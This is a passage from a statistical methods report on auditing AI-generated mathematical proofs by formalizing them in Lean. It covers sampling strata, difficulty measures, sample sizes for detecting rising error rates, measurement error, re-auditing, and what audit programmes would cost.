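The allocation rule depends on error rates that the auditors don't yet know, but rough guesses are good enough. If the auditors in the example assumed that all three fields had the same error rate, they would choose 156, 47 and 16 proofs, and the standard error would hardly change. Relying on a small pilot could be worse, because the formula would allocate no proofs to a field where the pilot found no flawed ones. The auditors should therefore set a minimum for every stratum.

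Auditors also have to limit the number of strata. Five fields at three levels of difficulty make 15 strata, so 166 audits would allow about 11 in each. Most of these groups of 11 would probably contain no flawed proofs, even if several percent of the proofs on the list were flawed.

### When the mix of fields changes

The overall error rate can rise even if the proofs in every field are as reliable as before. Suppose the next generation of models is better at algebraic geometry, and its 1,000 accepted proofs consist of 300 in combinatorics, 300 in analysis and 400 in algebraic geometry. If the error rate in each field stays the same, the overall rate rises from 4.1% to 5.3%.

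To separate the two effects, the auditors can calculate the new rate with the old weights, which here gives 4.1% again. They should publish both figures, because readers need the 5.3% to know how many accepted proofs are wrong and the 4.1% to see that expert acceptance is as reliable as before in each field. This adjustment works only if both audits include enough proofs from every field whose share changed a lot.

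### Measuring difficulty

Newer models also attempt harder problems, so auditors will want to compare proofs of similar difficulty. They can measure difficulty in several ways before the audit begins.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof | Known for every proof | Depends on how the model writes |
| Time the referees took | Reflects the work of checking | Careful referees also take longer |
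| Disagreement between referees | May point to flawed proofs | Persuasive writing may reduce it |
| Time a human needed to solve the problem | Does not depend on the AI proof | Unknown for open problems |
| Age of the problem | Easy to look up for famous problems | Some old problems have had little attention |

Proof length is the most convenient measure of difficulty, but it could make a new generation of models look better when nothing has improved. Suppose an older and a newer model each prove the same 300 theorems, and both have error rates of 1% on the 100 easy theorems, 4% on the 100 medium ones, and 10% on the 100 hard ones. The older model writes short proofs of the easy and medium theorems and long proofs of the hard ones, so its error rate is 2.5% for short proofs and 10% for long ones. The newer model also writes long proofs of the medium theorems, so its error rate is 1% for short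 proofs and 7% for long ones. Both rates are lower for the newer model, although each model got 15 of the 300 proofs wrong.

Referee time and disagreement also depend on the model's writing. They are still useful for choosing a sample within one generation of models, but to compare generations, auditors should prefer measures that depend only on the problem. For an open problem, they could show experts the statement without the AI proof and ask how long a specialist would probably need to solve it. The experts' guesses would be rough, but a new model's writing style could not affect them.

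Auditors also need to specify which kind of difficulty they are measuring. For example, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* rates each paper's main theorem from 1 to 5 by how hard it is to state in Lean. By October 2, AI systems had proved all 11 statements rated 2, but only 28 of the 36 rated 1, the easiest to state. A theorem that is easy to state can be hard to prove. Several theorems about finite groups have elementary statements but depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is more than ten thousand pages long.

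Ratings made after formalization would be worse still, because proofs that gave the formalizers trouble would look harder. Suppose an audit covers 100 easy proofs and 100 hard ones, with five flawed proofs in each group. Auditors who rate the proofs afterwards may classify four of the flawed easy proofs as hard. The measured error rate would then be 1 in 96 for easy proofs (1%) and 9 in 104 for hard ones (9%), instead of 5% for both. If the previous audit had rated its proofs in advance and also found 5% for both, the auditors would wrongly conclude that models had become more reliable on easy problems and less reliable on hard ones.

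Late ratings also make it harder to set the weights, which depend on how many proofs on the whole list are easy or hard. The auditors would have ratings only for the proofs they had formalized. They should therefore fix the ratings for the whole list before the draw, either by rating every proof or by using a measure they can look up.

### Fields that Lean does not cover

Some proofs are very hard to formalize because Lean lacks the mathematics they use. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that his company could not yet formalize proofs in many areas for this reason.

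The *Annals* dataset gives an idea of which areas these are. It includes Lean statements of the main theorems of 20 of the 50 number theory papers, but only 8 of the 54 in algebraic geometry, 3 of the 27 in differential geometry and none of the 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. The formalizers began with the easiest statements, so the low figures partly reflect their choices. But they also report that theorems involving moduli stacks, Shimura varieties or Kähler geometry are often essentially impossible to state in Lean currently.

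There is a different kind of gap in the statements that AI systems failed to prove. The public leaderboard of Lean lists 41 *Annals* theorems that the company Axiom Math had proved by October 15. The list doesn't include a theorem on symplectic monodromy or any of the dataset's theorems that rest on the classification of finite simple groups. This gap may close soon, since Axiom Math has already proved some large pieces of the classification, including the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable.

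Auditors should not use the leaderboard to predict how many of their own formalizations will succeed. According to Lean, the leaderboard consists of problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. An audit would also include proofs from fields where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions.

A missing theorem is easier to deal with than a missing definition. If an AI proof cites a published theorem that nobody has formalized, the formalizer can state that theorem in Lean and assume it is true, because the audit tests the AI's argument and not the earlier literature. Assuming cited theorems could save a lot of work. The formalization of Fermat's last theorem assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform for it, Claude had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. However, the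 formalizer must state the cited theorem exactly as published. AI models sometimes cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, and assuming the stronger version would hide the error.

If a definition is missing, someone has to write it and an expert has to check it, which can be a research project. Some proofs will therefore remain unfinished. Suppose auditors sample 200 proofs, complete 160 and find that 8 of those are flawed. The error rate is 5% among the completed proofs, but it could be from 4% (8/200) to 24% (48/200) in the whole sample, depending on how many of the 40 unfinished proofs are flawed.

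Dividing the results by field shows which fields the uncertainty comes from. Suppose that all 40 unfinished proofs are among the 80 in algebraic geometry, where the auditors found 3 flawed proofs in the 40 they completed. The other 120 proofs are all complete, and 5 are flawed, so the rate outside algebraic geometry is 4.2%. Within algebraic geometry, the rate could be from 4% to 54%, depending on how many of the unfinished proofs are flawed.

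The reason each attempt ended can also narrow the range. A missing definition gives little evidence about whether the proof is right, but a formalizer who has every definition and still can't get past a step may have found an error. Suppose 30 of the 40 attempts stopped because of missing definitions and 10 because of a difficult step. If the 30 have the same 5% error rate as the completed proofs, between 9.5 and 19.5 of the 200 proofs are flawed on average, or about 5% to 10%. This is much narrower than 4% to 24%, but it depends on an assumption that the auditors cannot check. Proofs that use unfamiliar definitions may well contain more errors, because fewer experts can read them closely, so the auditors should publish the wider range too.

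Leaving out the difficult fields would make the audit easier to complete, but its result would not apply to those fields. If the auditors added them back as Lean's library grew, comparisons between audits would also be misleading. In the budget example, 25 of the 800 proofs in combinatorics and analysis are flawed, a rate of 3.1%. If a later audit added algebraic geometry, the rate would rise to 4.1% even if the proofs in each field were as good as before. The auditors should therefore also publish a rate for only the fields that both audits covered.

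### Using an AI checker to choose proofs

Auditors can also form strata by how likely each proof is to be wrong, using two-phase sampling. An AI checker would first read the prose of every proof and score how likely it is to be flawed, which takes less work than formalizing it. The auditors would then formalize a large share of the high-scoring proofs and a smaller share of the low-scoring ones.

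Suppose that 41 of the 1,000 accepted proofs are flawed, and that the checker performs as OSVerify did on First Proof solutions, catching 58% of the flawed proofs and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones. The checker then gives a high score to 72 proofs, of which 24 are flawed. Suppose also that the auditors' budget covers 166 formalizations and, for simplicity, that every proof costs the same to formalize. Under the allocation rule, they formalize about half of the high-scoring proofs and a seventh of the others.

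| Score | Proofs | Flawed | Proofs to formalize | Expected flawed proofs found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Low | 928 | 17 | 130 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

The weight is the number of proofs on the list that each formalized proof represents. On average, the auditors will estimate 12 × 2 + 2.4 × 7.1, or about 41 flawed proofs, which is the correct number. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 166. A simple random sample would need about 260 formalizations to get the same standard error.

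The estimate is still sensitive to chance, because the auditors will find very few of the flawed proofs with low scores. Finding one more or one fewer of them changes the estimated error rate by 0.7 percentage points.

The method does not require a good checker. Because the auditors choose the selection probabilities, the weights correct for the uneven sampling even if the checker's scores are unrelated to real errors. In the example, such scores would raise the standard error to about 1.6 points, only slightly more than that of a simple random sample. A checker would probably do worse in an audit than OSVerify did in its test, since experts have already removed the most obvious errors, but the auditors would lose little by trying one.

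This also means auditors can switch to a better checker for the next generation without biasing the comparison. They can't do the same with formalizers, because formalizers who miss more errors or silently repair more of them will change the measured rate. The coordinator should score the whole list with one version of the checker before the draw and hide the scores from the formalizers, who might otherwise look harder for errors in proofs with suspicious scores.

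If the list is too long to score in full, the auditors can score a random sample of it. From 50,000 accepted proofs, for instance, they might score 5,000 and formalize 200 of those. They would then have to estimate how many proofs on the full list have high scores, which adds a little uncertainty to the final rate. They could also divide the proofs by field before applying the checker, but 200 formalizations are enough for only a few fields with two score groups in each.

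## How many proofs are needed to detect a rising rate

Auditors usually need hundreds of proofs from each generation of models to show that the error rate has risen, because flawed proofs are rare and small counts vary a lot by chance. A few dozen audits can show that the rate is not very high.

### What a single audit can show

Suppose auditors formalize 60 accepted proofs and find no flaws. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen proofs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 60 clean audits therefore rule out only error rates above about 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 300 clean audits.

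*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* found no confirmed substantive error in the ten principal results of OpenAI's August release. Even if those results had been a random sample and the reviewers had finished checking every one, ten would be too few to rule out a true error rate as high as 26%.

The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for a few small counts. They allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper limit for 0 flaws in 60 is slightly higher than the rule of three gives.

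| Flawed proofs found | Out of 60 | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.04% to 8.9% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% to 11.5% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.8% to 16.2% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 8 | 5.9% to 24.6% | 1.7% to 7.7% |

If auditors find 4 flawed proofs in 200 from one generation and 8 in 200 from the next, they have only weak evidence that the rate has risen. If the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would still happen nearly 40% of the time.

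### Comparing two generations

Auditors planning a comparison have to choose the smallest rise they want to detect, the power, and the significance level, which is the chance of reporting a change when there is none. The usual choices are 80% power and a 5% significance level. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

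n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The number 1.960 comes from the significance level (two-sided, so that the test can also detect a fall) and 0.842 from the power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives

(1.960 × 0.2412 + 0.842 × 0.2408)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,141

| Rise in the error rate | Proofs per generation | Flawed proofs expected, older generation | Flawed proofs expected, newer generation |
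|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,141 | 23 | 46 |
| 3% to 6% | 749 | 22 | 45 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% to 5% | 285 | 3 | 14 |
| 5% to 20% | 76 | 4 | 15 |
| 3% to 4% | 5,301 | 159 | 212 |

To detect a doubling in the rate of flawed proofs, auditors need to find about 22 flawed proofs in the older sample and 45 in the newer one, whatever the starting rate. When flaws are rarer, auditors have to formalize more proofs to find that many. With 200 proofs from each generation, they would detect a doubling from 3% to 6% only about 30% of the time.

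The formula is less accurate when the expected counts are small. A common correction raises the 76 proofs in the table to 88, and the 1,141 to 1,239. Auditors also need to allow for proofs they don't finish. If 10% remain unfinished, they need to start 1,268 to complete 1,141. This adjustment is enough only if the unfinished proofs are no more likely to be flawed than the rest.

The formula also assumes that the list of accepted proofs is much longer than the sample. If each generation's list contains only 1,000 proofs, auditors can't sample 1,141. They would need about 530 from each list to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% between the two lists. This would show only that more of the proofs on the later list are wrong, and some of the difference could be luck in which proofs the models happened to write.

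To show that the rate is stable, auditors have to do more than fail to detect a rise. They have to set a limit in advance, such as two percentage points, and rule out a larger rise. If the rate is really 3% in both generations, this takes about 900 proofs per generation, with 80% power and a 5% risk of missing a two-point rise.

### The effect of measurement errors

Suppose the audit flags 90% of flawed proofs and clears 98% of sound ones. If the true rate of flawed proofs rises from 2% to 4%, the observed rate rises from 3.76% to 5.52%. Because the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.76 and false alarms add noise, detecting the rise takes about twice as many proofs as it would with an error-free audit.

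| Sensitivity | Specificity | Proofs per generation to detect a rise from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,141 |
| 90% | 100% | 1,272 |
| 100% | 98% | 1,918 |
| 90% | 98% | 2,242 |
| 80% | 80% | 18,583 |

False alarms increase the number of proofs needed more than missed errors do, because nearly all the proofs are sound. *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* reports the same pattern in genetic studies of rare diseases, where counting healthy people as sick reduces statistical power much more than counting sick people as healthy. Having experts check every flag could reduce the number of proofs needed from 2,242 to 1,272.

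Misclassification is less harmful when the outcome is common. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial with 2,512 patients that used software to search medical records for doctors' discussions of the goals of care. The researchers expected such discussions for about a third of the patients. The smallest difference the trial could detect was 5.4 percentage points with perfect measurement, and still less than 10 points with 80% sensitivity and specificity.

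If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both generations, measurement errors make a real change harder to see but cannot create a false one. They are more troublesome when auditors want to know the rate itself, because they also have to estimate how often the audit is wrong. For a test of whether the true rate is below a limit α, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the squared standard error as

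r(1 − r)/n + α²s(1 − s)/k + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m

where r is the observed rate expected at the limit and n is the number of audited proofs. The audit's sensitivity s comes from testing it on k proofs known to be flawed, and its false alarm rate f from m proofs known to be sound. With α = 4%, 1,000 audited proofs, 60 known flawed proofs, 60 known sound ones and the error rates above, the last term accounts for 85% of the total and the middle one for less than 1%. Auditors should therefore include many more known sound proofs than proofs with planted errors.

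Existing tests of formalization are far too small for this purpose. *KAPPA* (2026) describes an AI system that checked three statistics papers in Lean. It found all the published errors and raised no false alarms. But a system that missed the errors in 63% of papers would still have a 5% chance of finding them in all three. The developers also knew about the corrections when they chose the papers, and they chose from papers that Mathlib could mostly express.

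### Ways to gain power

If the error rate rises by one point per generation, from 2% to 5% over four generations, auditors would need 3,826 proofs per generation to detect the first step, from 2% to 3%. A Cochran–Armitage test, which looks for a steady trend across all four generations, needs only about 530 per generation. However, auditors would have to wait for the fourth generation, and the test could miss a rate that rose and then fell.

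A trend test also avoids multiple comparisons. Four generations make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 20% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by six, but this raises the number of proofs needed from 1,141 to 1,761. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's less wasteful method to every pair, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they report.

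Auditors could check their results partway through and stop early if the answer is already clear. They have to plan for this, because each extra look is another chance of a false alarm. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* (Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues, 2023), repeated looks without correction raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 9% with two looks, 13% with four and 27% with twenty.

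O'Brien–Fleming boundaries keep the false-positive rate near 5% by requiring very strong evidence at the early looks. They increase the maximum sample only slightly. It rose from 500 to 502 per group with one early look that could stop the study only for a clear difference, and to 546 with 19 early looks that could also stop it for lack of a clear difference. Rules that make early stopping easier require a larger maximum sample. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replanned a completed cancer trial and found that it needed 702 patients with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and 838 with Pocock boundaries, which are less strict at the start. The Pocock design would have stopped the trial at the second look because the treatment seemed unlikely to succeed, while the O'Brien–Fleming design would have continued it.

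The easy proofs in an audit will be finished first, so an early look at the results would cover mainly easy proofs. The auditors should put the proofs in random order, divide them into batches, and look at the results only when a whole batch is done.

A Bayesian analysis can combine new results with earlier ones. Suppose auditors found 6 flawed proofs in 200 last time and find 12 in 200 now. If they give the old results half weight, the new estimate is (12 + 3) / (200 + 100), or 5%, instead of 6%. The estimate varies less by chance, but pooling hides part of the rise the audit is meant to detect. Pooling across fields within one generation of AI models is safer. For example, auditors who find 2 flawed proofs in 19 in algebraic geometry could combine that result with those from other fields, though they might underestimate the field's flaw rate if it really is higher.

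In the earlier example, an AI checker scored all the proofs and the audit oversampled the risky ones, which made 166 formalizations as informative as a simple random sample of 260. The same proportional reduction would lower 1,141 proofs to about 730, but the checker would have to score the whole list.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models on the same questions and analyzing the difference in their scores on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation cancels out. In one of the paper's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance by a third.

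Successive models could similarly prove the same theorems. Suppose 2% of the older model's accepted proofs and 4% of the newer model's are flawed, and the newer model also errs on half of the theorems the older one gets wrong. Auditors would then need 783 theorems instead of 1,141. But they could use only theorems for which experts had accepted both proofs, which would exclude any that only the newer model could prove. The older proofs may also have been in the newer model's training data.

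### Theorems from the same paper

All these calculations assume that the proofs are independent. Theorems from one paper often share lemmas, notation and mistakes, so auditors learn less from ten theorems in one paper than from ten in different papers. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test was three times as large once the calculation accounted for several questions sharing each passage.

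The formalizations by Bai and colleagues show how strong the effect can be. All the unfaithful items were in 7 of the 20 papers, and three of those papers had five or six each. Their counts for individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497, slightly more than the totals they state. The standard error is 0.96 percentage points if the items are treated as independent, but 1.83 if they are grouped by paper. The 497 items therefore estimate the rate only about as precisely as 137 independent items would.

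The simplest solution is to draw papers at random and audit one theorem from each, weighted by the number of eligible theorems in the paper. Auditors who take several theorems from a paper should calculate the standard error from the totals for each paper, as Miller does. A statistical model fitted to estimate the clustering can miss it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which such a model estimated no clustering even though the simulated data contained some. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical standard errors in language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

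### Why the rate may change for other reasons

Even a large, carefully calculated rise in the rate does not show that experts have become worse at finding errors, because the models, the problems and the auditors' tools also change.

| What changed | Likely effect on the measured rate | How auditors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Models attempt harder problems | Rises | Compare problems of equal difficulty |
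| New referees, or less time per proof | Rises or falls | Have one panel read proofs from both generations |
| Referees use AI to find errors | Falls | Record which tools each referee used |
| Formalizers notice more errors | Rises | Re-audit old proofs |
| Formalizers silently repair more errors | Falls | Plant errors in both audits |

AI assistance for referees is a particular problem because, if referees and formalizers use similar models, both may miss the same errors, and the measured error rate will fall further than the true one.

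A better tool can by itself greatly increase the reported rate of invalid proofs. When Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on First Proof solutions, it caught 58% of the invalid ones, while a vote among repeated judgments by the same AI model caught only 36%. An audit that switched from voting to OSVerify would report a rise of about 60% even if the proofs were no worse than before.

Something similar happened with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US school students to follow trends over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how the 1986 reading results suggested a substantial decline among 9- and 17-year-olds. The test had reused questions from 1984 in a different context, which an analysis reported by Education Week (1990) identified as the probable cause. The analysis concluded that a test used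 to measure change should itself stay the same.

NAEP later changed the test without losing the trend. In 2004, it gave about 28,000 students the old version and 46,000 the new one so it could compare the two, much as the IRS did when it changed how it drew its sample.

Counts of reported errors are an even worse guide. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (Fanelli, 2013) found that retractions of scientific papers rose because more journals issued them, while the number per retracting journal had not grown. Fanelli concluded that journals had become more willing to retract papers, and saw little evidence that misconduct had become more common.

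### Re-auditing old proofs

Auditors can check whether a rising rate comes from better tools or worse proofs by keeping the old sample and auditing it again with the current tools. Medical researchers have done this with tissue samples. UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005) describes a study of 1,858 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1990 and 1992. A pathologist examined their stored slides by current standards, without knowing the original scores, and rated about 55% of the cancers as more dangerous than the original pathologists had.

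The change in standards made treatment look better than it was. When mild cases move into a more serious category, the average patient in that category does better. By current standards, mortality appeared 28% lower than historical rates, although the same number of men had died.

Suppose an audit finds 22 flawed proofs in a sample of 750, and an audit of the next generation finds 45 in another 750. The rate seems to have doubled, from 2.9% to 6%. The auditors then run the second audit's newer tools on the old sample and find the same 22 flawed proofs and 12 more, a rate of 4.5%. About half of the apparent rise came from better tools, and the rest, from 4.5% to 6%, could easily be chance. Auditors would need about 3,470 proofs per generation to reliably detect a rise of that size.

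The change in the tools is much easier to detect, because both audits cover the same proofs. If the old and new tools were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all 12 would go the same way only about once in 2,000 times.

The auditors have to re-audit proofs that passed as well as those that failed, or they would miss the 12. They follow the same blinding rules as in the first audit. They should also keep the old sample private where they can, so that newer AI formalizers do not learn its errors in training.

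Re-auditing could be fairly cheap because the auditors already have the prepared texts, the library material and reviewed formal statements. Only the two machine runs and the adjudication remain, which would cost about $370 per completed proof under the earlier cost assumptions.

However, the old formal statements may contain mistakes too. After people had written and reviewed the 50 statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, AI models found errors in the formalization of 11 papers. Auditors should use current tools to check the old statements before reusing them, and correct the earlier results where necessary.

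To check whether the referees have changed, which re-auditing does not show, a current panel would have to read some of the old proofs again, including rejected ones, without knowing which generation they came from.

### What three sizes of programme could detect

The earlier estimate of $4,100 per completed audit, which includes about 32 hours of human work, can be used to price a whole programme. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October, so auditors may have only about four months before the next generation of models is released.

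| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed audits per generation | 60 | 435 | 1,141 |
| Cost per generation | $250,000 | $1.8 million | $4.7 million |
| Human work | 1,900 hours | 14,000 hours | 37,000 hours |
| Full-time staff needed to finish in four months | 3 | 22 | 57 |
| Highest plausible rate if no flaws appear | 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Smallest rise detectable from 2% | to 17% | to 5.6% | to 4% |
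| Smallest rise detectable from 5% | to 23% | to 10% | to 7.9% |

These figures assume independent proofs and perfect measurement. A first comparison requires audits of two generations, which doubles the cost. If the formalizers shared one set of reviewed statements, the cost of the large programme would fall to about $3.2 million per generation.

Machine costs could also be much higher than the $65 per run assumed earlier. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that formalizing seven research papers would have cost $13,681 at public prices, or nearly $2,000 each, although the researchers used subscriptions and paid only about $1,200 in total. At $2,000 per run, the large programme would cost about $9.5 million per generation. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports spending about $16,000 on 13 finished papers and roughly five in progress, which is between $65 and $2,000 per paper and excludes the human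 checking of statements. A few proofs could cost far more. Formalizing the theorem in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* took 30 billion tokens, and the part billed by the token cost more than $10,000.

The small programme could test the procedure and rule out a very high error rate, but it would miss any likely change. The large programme could detect a rise from 2% to 4%, but it would need 57 people who know both Lean and the relevant fields, and there may not be enough proofs. Even if experts accepted every main result in OpenAI's October release that had no Lean version, there would be only about 200 to audit.

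The medium programme is the most useful of the three if its funders can commit to several generations. It would detect a doubling from 5% within one generation. If the rate rose from 2% to 5% by one percentage point per generation, a trend test would have about a 72% chance of detecting the rise after four generations, or about 16 months. The four audits would cost about $7 million, and re-auditing the previous generation's 435 proofs would add about $160,000 per round.
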